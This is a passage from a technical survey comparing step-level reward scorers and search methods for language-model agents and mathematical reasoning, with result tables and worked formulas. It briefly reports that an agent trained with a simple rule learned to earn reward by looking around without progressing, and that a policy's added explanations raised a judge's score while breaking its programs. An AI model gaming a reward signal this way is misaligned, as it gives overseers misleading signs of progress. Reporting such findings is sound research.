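| AgentRM | Llama 3, 70 billion | 62.4 | 74.9 | 12.6 |
| Zhai and colleagues | Phi-3-mini (source of the data) | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Zhai and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Zhai and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
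| Zhai and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

Xia and colleagues see larger gains for stronger policies, while Zhai and colleagues see smaller ones. A plausible reason for the first result is that a very weak policy seldom produces a good attempt for the scorer to select. Zhai and colleagues attribute their result to the scorer's unfamiliarity with other models' actions. However, their guided agents all finish between 0.60 and 0.64 despite different starting scores, which would also happen if the scorer or the environment imposed a common ceiling. If the scorer is the cause, a policy that already exceeds 0.64 might gain nothing from it or do worse.

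A scorer can also raise a new policy's average score while badly hurting its performance on one task. With Qwen2.5-14B, a policy from a different model family, AgentRM raised the overall score from 52.1 to 59.3, but the score on a task that involves looking up information with tools fell from 80.0 to 48.3. AgentRM had improved results on that task for its own base model and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A developer who changes the policy therefore has to retest the scorer on each kind of task.

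The older environments can't show how much these scorers would help the strongest agents. Xia and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy, trained on ALFWorld and guided by beam search, already completes 96.3% of ALFWorld tasks, so a better policy or scorer could add at most 3.7 percentage points.

A higher success rate also doesn't show whether the individual scores are right. On pairs of actions held out from training, Zhai and colleagues' scorer scored the better action higher 83% of the time on WebShop but only 67% of the time on HotPotQA, where it still raised the average reward by three quarters. Each pair compared an action from the best attempt with the lowest-valued alternative, so closer choices are probably harder. The tree's own estimates also determined which action counted as better. Xi and colleagues show that their scorer rates steps in successful attempts higher than steps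 in failed ones, but a scorer that only recognised easy tasks would do the same. To test whether a scorer can distinguish a sound step in a failed attempt from the mistake that ruined it, researchers need step labels that don't come from the outcome.

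## Agent trials with scorers built from judgements, model probabilities or formal rules

To label a fifty-step attempt by estimating the value after each step from eight rollouts, an agent may have to take up to 9,800 further actions. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, consider this infeasible at scale for agents, partly because many of their actions are irreversible. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, also cite irreversibility when they rule out choosing among complete attempts at tasks such as booking a flight.

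Rollouts are also uninformative when they all fail. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a small model at the start of training failed all eight attempts at 9 of the first 16 household tasks in ALFWorld and 14 of the first 16 shopping tasks in WebShop.

Researchers have therefore looked for other sources of step scores. A language model can judge the steps, a trained model's probabilities can show which steps its training favoured, and in formal planning problems a program can compute exactly how good a step is.

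### Judging steps during a search

In 2024, Koh and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to judge the value of states in their best-first search. The judge received the instruction, screenshots of the pages so far, the agent's actions and the current web address. It answered that the task was complete (1), that the agent was on the way to completing it (0.5), or neither (0), and the state's score was the average of 20 answers. This score is not quite a probability of success, because 0.5 can mean that all 20 answers were "on the way" or that half were "complete" and half were "neither".

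The search raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, which has 910 tasks on copies of a shop, a forum and a classifieds site, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena. Other agents in the same comparison reached over 40% on WebArena without this search, so the more lasting result is a test of different scorers on 200 VisualWebArena tasks:

| Scorer in the search | Success rate |
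|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one answer per state | 28.5% |
| LLaVA (34 billion parameters), 20 answers | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, 5 answers | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20 answers | 37.0% |
| True reward | 43.5% |

Twenty answers from the weaker LLaVA model did about as well as one answer from GPT-4o, so averaging accounted for much of the benefit. Another scorer could exceed the figure for the true reward, because that reward is 0 for every unfinished state and can't help the search rank them. The GPT-4o judge was less useful for choosing among complete attempts, where success levelled off at 30% after about seven attempts.

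Judging every state with a large model costs a lot. Kim and colleagues put the price of a GPT-4o tree search over all of WebArena at about $14,000, or $17 per task. They trained a smaller scorer, Web-Shepherd, in versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It first turns the instruction into a checklist of subgoals, usually three to five. For each proposed action, it then writes a short assessment and judges whether each subgoal is complete ("Yes"), under way ("In Progress") or neither ("No"). The score uses the probabilities of these words:

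score = average over the checklist of [ P(Yes) + 0.5 · P(In Progress) ]

Suppose the trip-booking agent's checklist is to find a flight, find a hotel, check the total price and pay. If the probabilities of "Yes" for these items are 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, and those of "In Progress" are 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the items score 0.95, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The action's score is the average of these, 0.39.

The training data came from people who wrote instructions for real websites and demonstrated how to carry them out. GPT-4o wrote the checklists, and several models proposed alternatives to the human's actions, which gave about 40,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected action. An alternative can be as good as the human's choice, so Kim and colleagues used rules to remove many of these cases. They also kept the checklists' subgoals broad so that agents would not be penalized for applying two filters in a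 different order.

The scorer was tested on WebArena-lite, a corrected set of 165 WebArena tasks. At each step, the policy proposed five actions and the agent took the one with the highest score.

| Scorer | GPT-4o-mini as policy | GPT-4o as policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge, no checklist | 15.8% | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge, with checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
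| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion | 34.6% | 39.4% |

The weaker policy's gain of 10.9 points amounts to 18 tasks. The untrained judge made results worse in two of its three trials. With the weaker policy, it did harm when used without the checklist and had no effect with it. Kim and colleagues estimate that Web-Shepherd costs about a tenth as much to run as GPT-4o-mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o.

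The checklist scorer's most common errors show the limits of judging by subgoals. It sometimes gave scrolling a low score when the needed information was just below the visible part of the page. It also overlooked the effects of earlier actions, which led the agent to repeat them, and wrote checklist items that were impossible to complete on the site, such as using a filter that did not exist. A checklist score measures how much of the task appears to be done, which can differ from the chance of finishing it. For example, buying a non-refundable ticket before checking the hotel would complete a subgoal and could raise the score, even though it lowers the chance of finishing the task.

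Web-Shepherd needed human demonstrations. Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, trained a value model with neither demonstrations nor rewards. Their model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, first scores the pages that the agent can reach from its current page. The current page then gets a new label:

label(s) = γ · max V(s′)

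where s′ is any page one action away and γ discounts later value. If a page of search results leads to three products that the model values at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, its label is 0.8γ. Looking at the products tells the model more than looking at the list, so the new label should be better than its first guess. The model also trains on a written account of the lookahead: the best action, the page it leads to and the reason for that page's score. At test time, it writes such an account from imagination, without visiting the pages.

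Mendes and Ritter collected about 1,500 examples from 50 WebShop tasks to train a scorer. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the policy, the trained scorer raised success on 500 test tasks from 26.4% to 36.6%, compared with 40.6% when GPT-4o was the scorer. With GPT-4o as the policy, success was 40.6% with the trained scorer and 40.8% with GPT-4o as the scorer. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so these rates overstate how often a single attempt would succeed.

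The written account seems to matter more than the labels. In a smaller test, success was 30% before training, 34% after training on the labels alone and 42% after training on the full accounts. The method also cost a thirty-seventh as much as an earlier Monte Carlo tree search, visited about half as many pages and never had to press "Buy Now" to check whether a product was right. However, no true reward corrects the scores, whereas Xi and colleagues' temporal-difference labels, which also use the scorer's own forecasts, end in a real result. Here, if the model overrates a type of page, the maximum passes that error back to every page that leads there. A second round of training on WebShop brought no further gain.

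All these scorers judge what they can read or see, which is often not enough in data analysis. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported drawing a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map. Its code ran without an error message, but the zone was missing from the picture. Existing scorers passed such "silent errors". They also gave low scores to harmless errors, as when an agent guessed a column name, got an error message and learned the right name from it.

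Their scorer, DataPRM, has 4 billion parameters. Before scoring each of the agent's steps, it writes and runs its own code on the data, and can call other models to read a document or an image. It gives the step a score of 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it contains a mistake that the agent can correct from the feedback, and 0 if it contains an irrecoverable mistake. It also writes down its reasons and can consult them when scoring later steps.

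To make training data, Qiu and colleagues had a large model attempt each task four times and kept only tasks on which the answers differed. Language models labelled the steps using error descriptions checked by human experts. In 100 spot checks, the labels matched human judgement 86% of the time. The final set has over 7,000 examples.

On DABStep, a set of data-analysis questions, using DataPRM to choose among 16 attempts gave the correct answer 40.9% of the time. A majority vote gave 38.0%, and the 235-billion-parameter policy judging its own attempts gave 39.8%. A 72-billion-parameter scorer for mathematics gave 29.1%, and did worse with 16 attempts than with 8. On 78 tasks from ScienceAgentBench, DataPRM's choices solved 20 and the majority vote solved 18, too small a difference to mean much.

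Running code helped more with four attempts to choose from than with 16. With four, a version that only reasoned about the text reached 33.8%, a version that also ran code over several turns reached 36.7%, and the full scorer with the middle grade reached 37.1%. With 16, the figures were 38.9%, 39.8% and 40.9%, respectively. DataPRM used about 21,000 tokens per judgement, three times as many as a scorer that only reasons. Qiu and colleagues also used DataPRM in training, where the average step score made up half the reward. The resulting policy did better on two other data-analysis tests than one trained only on final answers.

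### Judgements as a training signal

In training, a judge can say something about steps even when every attempt fails. The method of Fan and colleagues, DM-PRM, uses a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with a probability. After each attempt, the model receives the full log and one question per step, which asks whether that step made progress towards completing the task. If p is the probability of "yes", the step's credit is

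c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of p over all steps in the eight attempts at the task. The training method computes its usual advantage, and DM-PRM adds w · c to it, with w setting the weight. In the first round on ALFWorld, the average p was 0.15 over all steps, 0.37 for picking something up and 0.09 for looking around. If σ were 0.15, a typical pick-up would get a credit of about +1.5 and a typical look around −0.4.

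Fan and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and added this credit to GRPO and two related methods, GiGPO and GraphGPO. Those two methods already compare steps using states that recur across attempts.

| Training method (success without → with DM-PRM) | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
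| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

The gain over GRPO is large, and on ALFWorld it appeared in all three training runs. The gain is much smaller over a method that already gives steps separate credit. The questions cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run and took under 2% of the training time. The runs finished sooner than with GRPO alone because the agents learned to complete tasks in fewer steps.

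Fan and colleagues tried replacing the judge with a simple rule that gave 1 to every valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier step, and 0 to the rest. After 60 rounds, validation success was 11.7% with the rule, 32.0% with plain GRPO and 71.1% with DM-PRM, in one run each. The agent trained with the rule had learned to look around and examine things, which earned reward without helping the task.

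The same scores can also mislead training if steps are compared with the wrong baseline. An untrained agent in WebShop usually buys the wrong product, so buying averaged a score of 0.08 and searching 0.46. Comparing every step with the overall average trained the agent to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues therefore compared each WebShop step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases. They acknowledge that the credit lacks the potential-based form that would guarantee an unchanged best policy.

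DM-PRM needs no step labels for training, but it depends on human knowledge of each environment. For ALFWorld, the researchers specified in the question that opening an unsearched place counts as progress and returning to a searched one without a reason does not. For WebShop, they chose among four wordings by testing them on scripted episodes with known good and bad steps. The log includes the final outcome, which is suitable for training but prevents the method from scoring an agent's next action in the same way. The kind of step explained several times more of the variation in ALFWorld scores than the outcome did, so the scores did not merely reflect the outcome.

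DM-PRM puts the judge's number directly into the update. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a judge only to decide where rollouts are worth the cost. Their method, ProVer, works on tasks where some of the eight attempts succeed, but fewer than half:

1. The judge compares a successful attempt with the failed ones and proposes a segment of at most four consecutive steps that may have made the difference.
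2. The system restores the state before the segment and the state after it, and the policy makes eight rollouts from each.
3. The difference between the two success rates is the estimated advantage of the segment.
4. If the difference is positive, training adds it to the advantage of every step in the segment. Otherwise nothing changes.

If two of eight rollouts succeed when started before the segment and six of eight succeed when started after it, the segment's steps gain 0.5. Jung and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3.5 and tested them on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, in which the agent answers questions by searching a collection of documents.

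| Training method (average over three tests) | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Credit directly from a judge | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

Extra attempts alone did not help, so the gain comes from where ProVer uses them. The choice of segment also matters. The larger model scored 98.3% on ALFWorld, 47.9% on WebShop and 47.0% on SearchQA when the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, chose the segments, and 94.0%, 42.4% and 42.8% when they were chosen at random. On SearchQA, rollouts gave a positive estimate for 62.5% of the judge's proposals and 19.5% of the random ones. The full-size GPT-5.4 chose no better, which makes sense if the judge only has to identify roughly the right place.

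These results support checking the judge, but they don't contradict the large gains from DM-PRM. In Jung and colleagues' comparison, the judge that gave credit directly used only two grades, and the GRPO baseline already scored 84% and 94% on ALFWorld, which left less room to improve.

Estimates from eight rollouts per state are noisy. If the policy succeeds half the time both before and after a segment, the rollouts after it will still do better by chance about 40% of the time. ProVer rewards these cases but ignores the equally common ones where the later rollouts do worse by chance, so its bonuses are too large on average. The policy also learns nothing extra from tasks on which every attempt fails. It generated only 2% to 17% more tokens per update than with GRPO, but ProVer requires an environment that can return to an earlier state.

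### Scores from a trained model's probabilities

Some scores require neither a judge nor rollouts. Developers usually finish a language model with reinforcement learning that rewards good results but penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version, the reference model. In its standard form, this training maximises the expected total of

reward − β · log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reaches the best possible policy π*, that policy satisfies

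π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β )

The better an action's prospects, the more training raises its probability. Rearranging the formula gives

β · log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The scaled log ratio on the left, often called the implicit reward, is therefore an advantage. Q and V here include the penalties, and V is not the plain average from earlier. In the trip example, suppose the reference model picks the hotel check (Q = 0.75) and the non-refundable ticket (Q = 0.25) equally often, and β is 0.5. Then V = 0.56, and training moves the probabilities to 73% for the check and 27% for the ticket. The scaled log ratios are 0.5 · log(0.73/0.5) = 0.19 for the check and 0.5 · log(0.27/0.5) = −0.31 for the ticket, which equal the Q − V values of 0.75 − 0.56 and 0.25 − 0.56.

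The implicit reward model that Xia and colleagues tested used the same ratio, but they trained a model to produce it. Oh and colleagues take the ratio from two published versions of an ordinary model and call it the "progress advantage". They also explain why it should work for agents. When a model writes text by itself, each word determines the next state, so the intermediate values cancel and the log ratios for a whole text add up to its reward minus a constant. That sum no longer holds when an environment can reply in different ways, but each log ratio is still an advantage because Q already averages over the possible replies. Unlike a change in value, it therefore doesn't penalise a sound step for an unlucky reply.

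The proof assumes that training found the best policy for its objective and used π_ref as its reference. The score is useful only if the rewards in that training also resemble success on the new task. Oh and colleagues note that outsiders can hardly check whether training found the best policy, because developers rarely publish the details. Many training methods have no explicit penalty and instead clip the size of each update. Oh and colleagues show that keeping the ratio close to 1 keeps the model close to the reference. But clipping usually limits one update at a time, and many updates can add up to a large change.

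They tested the score by using it to choose among eight attempts in four environments: multi-turn tool calling (BFCLv4), WebShop, general tasks with tools (AgentDojo) and airline customer service (τ²-bench). The baseline was a single attempt in which the model always chose its most likely output.

| Test | Gemma4-4B: single attempt | Gemma4-4B: best of eight | Qwen3.5-9B: single attempt | Qwen3.5-9B: best of eight |
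|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 19.0% | 19.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| WebShop | 32.0% | 45.0% | 21.0% | 42.0% |
| AgentDojo | 48.5% | 43.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| Airline service | 34.0% | 48.0% | 60.0% | 72.0% |

The score helped a great deal in two environments and not at all in the other two. On AgentDojo, it still picked better than chance among the eight attempts, but random sampling had made those attempts worse than the single attempt. Averaged over the four environments, the score beat every trained scorer in the comparison, including one with 14 billion parameters. However, those scorers had not been trained on these tasks, and Oh and colleagues chose the best way to combine token scores separately for each task. They report that using one fixed rule for all tasks also beat the baselines.

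A second test measured how well the score separated successful attempts from failed ones, using the probability that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure (0.5 is chance). In the airline tasks, this probability was between 0.72 and 0.87 for the progress advantage across four models, and between 0.52 and 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a prompted judge. In the retail tasks, the judge was clearly better for three of the four models, reaching up to 0.90 while the progress advantage reached at most 0.72. The retail result deserves more weight because there were only 50 airline tasks.

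Using the wrong reference can remove most of the benefit. Oh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two puzzle games, starting from a known reference, and then used the score to choose among 128 attempts per puzzle. In Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes to targets, scoring with the true reference found a successful attempt for every puzzle. Scoring with an earlier base model instead beat a random choice by only 4.1 points. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, even the true reference fell far short of a perfect choice. The ratio measures the quality of the agent's choices, so it can't identify attempts that succeeded through luck.

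### Exact labels from a formal planner

A program can label steps without error if it has a complete description of the task. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, use problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which specifies the possible actions, the conditions each requires and the changes it makes. A planner can then calculate the shortest route to the goal from any state.

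Suppose block A sits on block B, block C stands beside them, and the goal is to have B on C. The shortest plan is to take A off B, put A down, pick up B and place it on C. The labelling program samples random actions for the first step, including impossible ones, and checks each of them in turn:

1. Do the rules allow the action? "Pick up B" fails, because A is on top of it, and gets 0.
2. Can the planner still reach the goal afterwards? If not, the action gets 0.25. This can't happen with blocks, but it happens in Sokoban when the player pushes a box into a corner.
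3. Does the best plan from the new state go back to an earlier state? After "pick up C", the agent has to put C down again, so this action gets 0.5.
4. Does the action belong to a shortest plan? "Take A off B" does and gets 1. A legal action on a longer route that never doubles back gets 0.75.

The program turns each labelled action into a sentence, takes the best action and repeats the procedure from the new state until it reaches the goal. Pisano and Navigli labelled 984,974 steps from 14,714 problems in 11 planning domains this way. The method needs only ordinary processors and no calls to a language model.

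They added these steps to existing training sets for scorers and measured how well the scorers found the first mistake in written solutions. None of these tests involves an agent. ProcessBench covers mathematics, and the MR-Ben column covers biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic. The scores balance catching errors against false alarms.

| Scorer (without → with planning data) | ProcessBench | MR-Ben, other subjects |
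|---|---|---|
| Qwen, human step labels | 60.6 → 62.9 | 27.6 → 33.5 |
| Llama, human step labels | 46.9 → 49.3 | 25.9 → 35.7 |
| Qwen, labels from rollouts | 30.4 → 44.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mathematics scorer | 73.5 → 73.6 | 28.2 → 31.8 |

The planning data helped most where the original scorer was weak, and hardly changed the strongest scorer's results in mathematics. Part of the gain may come from having more data, since no scorer was trained on an equal amount of other material for comparison. The improvement in other subjects is still notable, because the planning problems contain no biology or medicine. Pisano and Navigli suggest that learning to check whether each action meets its conditions also helps scorers check ordinary text.

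An agent would need a different scale. This one gives an impossible action 0 and an action that makes the goal unreachable 0.25, but an impossible click on a website only produces an error message, while an irreversible mistake makes the task fail. The labels are exact as categories, but their scores are a choice and don't estimate value. The program also advances only along shortest plans, so it never labels a step taken after a mistake, although agents often take such steps.

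### Costs and likely failures

| Source of the score | What a high score means | Main cost | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The step appears correct or useful | At least one model call per step or attempt | Convincing steps with hidden faults, or goals missing from the criteria |
| Model's own lookahead | The step leads to a page that the model rates highly | Visiting neighbouring pages during training | Pages that the model consistently overrates |
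| Judge with rollouts | The policy succeeds more often after the segment | Rollouts from two states | Environments that can't go back |
| Probability ratio | Training made the step more likely | Running two models over the text | A wrong reference, or tasks unlike those in training |
| Planner | The step is legal and on a short route | Writing a formal description of the task | Tasks with unknown facts or unclear goals |

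The probability ratio is the easiest scorer to apply because it needs no new labels or training, but it requires the token probabilities of both models, so an outside developer can't compute it for a commercial model whose probabilities are private. A judge works with any policy, and its user can change the criteria by rewriting a question. That flexibility also makes it easier to leave out a criterion, as with a checklist that rewards buying the ticket. Running code or checking with rollouts makes the score depend less on how good a step looks, but takes more computation as tasks get longer.

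In the form that Pisano and Navigli use, the planner knows the complete state from the start, so it gains nothing by gathering information. If the hotel has rooms, the shortest plan is to buy the ticket and book the hotel, and checking availability first is a wasted move. But an agent that doesn't know whether the hotel has rooms should check. A scorer trained only on this planner's labels could therefore mark down the information-gathering that agents need most.

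## Experiments that vary the scorer's accuracy or the search method

Most of the trials so far paired a new scorer with only one or two ways of using it, so they can't show how accurate a scorer must be before a more elaborate search is worth the extra computation. To address this, some experiments vary the scorer's error rate while keeping the search methods fixed, and others vary the search method while keeping the scorer fixed. Most of this work uses mathematics or programming problems, and only a few studies test agents.

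### Setting the scorer's accuracy

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, built a scorer whose accuracy they could set. It returns the true score, s, with probability τ and the inverted score, 1 − s, otherwise. For grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), the language model writes a short Python program, and s is 1 if the program gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. For database questions (from the Spider dataset and the harder Bird), the model writes an SQL query, and s measures how much the query's results overlap with the correct ones.

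If s is 0 or 1 and τ is 0.9, a right program scores higher than a wrong one 81% of the time, ties with it 18% of the time, and scores lower 1% of the time. Breaking ties at random gives a selection error of 10%. A real scorer with the same selection error may have few ties and make nearly all of its errors by rating the wrong program higher.

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of using these scores, all with CodeLlama-13B as the policy:

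- Re-ranking is best-of-N with five programs.
- In iterative correction, the policy rewrites the best program for up to ten rounds. It stops early if the score passes 0.99 or hasn't improved for three rounds.
- Tree search adds one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time. The policy completes each partial program, and a step's score is the highest score among its completions.

Re-ranking improved steadily as the scorer's accuracy (τ) rose. Tree search did worse than both other methods when τ was 0.8 or lower, but improved sharply at 0.9 and began to beat them. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until τ reached 1. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long, mainly because of the many completions it had to generate.

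Tree search is probably sensitive to scorer errors partly because it takes the maximum score over a step's completions. Suppose all five completions of a bad step are wrong. If the scorer inverts one score in five (τ = 0.8), the probability that at least one completion gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. At τ = 0.9, it is still 0.41. This risk recurs at every step, so errors compound as in the earlier pruning calculation.

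Even a perfect scorer gave tree search only a modest advantage:

| Share solved with τ = 1 | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
| Bird | 27.0% | 32.7% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K | 64.1% | 66.0% | 73.0% |

Tree search beats re-ranking by a statistically significant margin only on Spider. Chen and colleagues ran tree search on only 100 of the 500 GSM8K problems because it was so slow.

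The Bird result shows how a search can fail without any scoring errors. Iterative correction solved 25 questions that tree search missed, and in 12 of them tree search had chosen wrongly between partial queries with equal scores. Early in a search, the policy may not yet have found a correct program, so all steps score 0 and the search chooses between them arbitrarily. The true reward had the same weakness in Koh and colleagues' search on web tasks.

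### Real judges in the same searches

Chen and colleagues then replaced the artificial scorer with language models. They asked each model whether a program was correct and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. GPT-4-Turbo scored the right program above the wrong one in 76.5% of pairs on Spider, 76.2% on Bird and 93.8% on GSM8K. CodeLlama-13B did so in 58.2%, 49.4% and 62.2%. GPT-4-Turbo was therefore accurate enough only in mathematics. It was too expensive to use in the searches, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have made tree search worthwhile in mathematics.

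Chen and colleagues made GPT-3.5-Turbo a more accurate judge of queries by running them. They had examined a sample of 50 pairs that CodeLlama misjudged on Bird, and in half of them CodeLlama had given the higher score to a query that would not run. They therefore gave 0 to any query that failed to run and showed the judge the results of the others. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 90.0% on Spider and from 64.3% to 89.2% on Bird.

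Tree search still brought no real gain over re-ranking. With this improved judge, it solved 66.0% of Spider questions, compared with 67.0% for re-ranking. On Bird, tree search solved 22.7% and re-ranking 22.3%, but tree search took an average of 263 seconds per question, compared with 18 for re-ranking. An accuracy of 90% was therefore not enough with a real judge. One likely reason is that a real judge's errors are not random. If it misreads a question, it may overrate every program that contains the same misreading. Chen and colleagues also measured accuracy on a fixed set of programs, whereas a search generates new ones and keeps those that the judge scores highly.

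One error analysis covered 28 Spider questions that re-ranking solved and tree search did not. The judge was a fine-tuned version of CodeLlama that could also see the programs' results. In 17 cases, it scored a wrong program above a right one. In the other 11, the search stopped before finding a right program.

Some of this study's limits come from its models. Re-ranking with a perfect scorer solved only 27% of Bird because the 13-billion-parameter policy rarely wrote a correct query in five attempts. That policy also made iterative correction collapse in mathematics. When told to fix a program, it often added explanations in ordinary language, which raised the judge's score but stopped the program from running. Accuracy fell to 10.2% when CodeLlama judged its own programs, compared with 39.4% for a single attempt. The judges also had to answer in one word without reasoning first. Newer judges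 can reason at length and run code, so the 76% figures no longer show what judges can do. Tests against labelled trajectories can measure how accurately they judge agents' steps, which is a separate question.

The 90% threshold also comes from tests with one policy, one way of scoring steps and one pattern of random errors, and it would probably change if any of these did. More generally, the scorer's mistakes can do more harm when a method relies on the scorer for more of its decisions.

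### One scorer with several search methods

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, varied only the search method. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the scorer was a process reward model of the same size and family. The table gives averages over 23 sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated |
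|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among eight solutions | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Best of eight solutions, by last step's score | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Best of 6 options at each step | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Best of 20 options at each step | 71.2% | 187 million |
| Beam search keeping four partial solutions | 71.8–71.9% | 202–210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Best-first search | 46.0–48.1% | 652–680 million |

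No search beat best-of-eight, although there was room for improvement. At least one of the eight solutions was right on 79.8% of problems.

Monte Carlo tree search had a lower average than best-of-eight because of one problem set, MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics), on which it scored 31.7% and best-of-eight scored 74.0%. On the other 22 sets, tree search averaged 73.0% and best-of-eight 72.6%. The two methods therefore seem about equally accurate, but tree search used eleven times as many tokens.

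Best-first search failed for a different reason. It finished a solution on only 53% to 57% of problems, perhaps because scores fell as solutions grew longer, so the search kept returning to shorter ones.

Cinquin and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the scorer. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on problem sets unlike those in the scorer's training data. Their version of Monte Carlo tree search uses only the scores of finished solutions, which may be why it ranked best among the tree searches. Choosing among 20 options at each step did slightly worse than choosing among six, although the extra options should have helped if the scorer gave the best option the highest score.

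Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, reached the opposite conclusion. When the policy could generate many tokens per problem, Monte Carlo tree search was the most accurate method, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. When they limited running time instead, best-of-N was the most accurate at short limits, and tree search overtook it at longer ones. They present this comparison in graphs, so the size of the lead is harder to judge than in Cinquin and colleagues' tables.

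The search comparison covers only mathematics, despite the paper's title. The paper's programming results come from choosing among four or eight finished programs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 14.2% with one attempt and 22.6% when a scorer trained on mathematics chose among eight. With a scorer trained on code, the policy scored 18.7%. A mathematics scorer can therefore help choose programs, but these results don't show that tree search helps write them.

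*Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) falls between these two studies. With a policy based on Mistral-7B and a process reward model, best-of-N solved 35.2% of problems in the MATH dataset using about 2,400 tokens per problem. Beam search solved 37.8% with 6,500 tokens. A more efficient tree search solved 37.2% with 2,700 tokens, two percentage points more than best-of-N with only about 300 more tokens per problem.

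### Scorers that help best-of-N but hurt beam search

The kind of labels used to train a scorer can determine whether it is suitable for search. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several scorers, each built on a 4-billion-parameter model, on 500 MATH problems. The policy in the table is Qwen3-1.7B, which solves 65.8% of the problems in one attempt. The best-of-N column averages the results for N from 8 to 128. Beam search kept four partial solutions and tried 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each.

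| Scorer's training labels | Best-of-N | Beam search with 4, 8 and 12 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | 76.0% | 62.3%, 59.8%, 61.4% |
| Final outcomes | 77.9% | 73.1%, 75.2%, 74.9% |
| Both, with Gan and colleagues' method | 78.3% | 76.0%, 78.6%, 79.8% |

The scorer trained on human step labels raised accuracy by ten points when it chose among finished solutions (best-of-N). When it guided beam search, accuracy fell below that of a single attempt. The budgets differed, but the policy, the problems and the scorer's training method were the same, so a good best-of-N result does not guarantee that a scorer can guide a search well.

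The outcome-trained scorer learned to predict the final result from every step, so its scores estimate value, the quantity a search needs. In beam search, it performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter process reward model that had far more step-level training data and reached 74.0% to 75.8%. The human labels instead mark whether steps are correct, and annotators stopped at the first error, so these labels provide little training data on what happens after a mistake.

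Gan and colleagues combine both kinds of label by estimating two probabilities for each step: the probability b that the step breaks a sound solution, and the probability r that it repairs a faulty one. If v is the probability that the solution was sound before the step, the probability afterwards is

v · (1 − b) + (1 − v) · r

Suppose v is 0.9 and the next step looks doubtful, with b = 0.3 and r = 0.1. The score falls to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. If the following step corrects the mistake, with b = 0.02 and r = 0.8, the score rises to 0.92. Human labels train the scores after individual steps. The outcome label trains the score after the last step, and because that score depends on all the earlier values of b and r, the label trains those too.

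In a separate comparison on two problem sets, beam search averaged 72.2% with the full method, 68.9% without the repair probability, 69.5% without step labels and 59.7% without outcome labels. Removing step labels also lowered the method's score on ProcessBench, the error-detection test described earlier, from 65.8 to 56.2, but barely changed best-of-N accuracy.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

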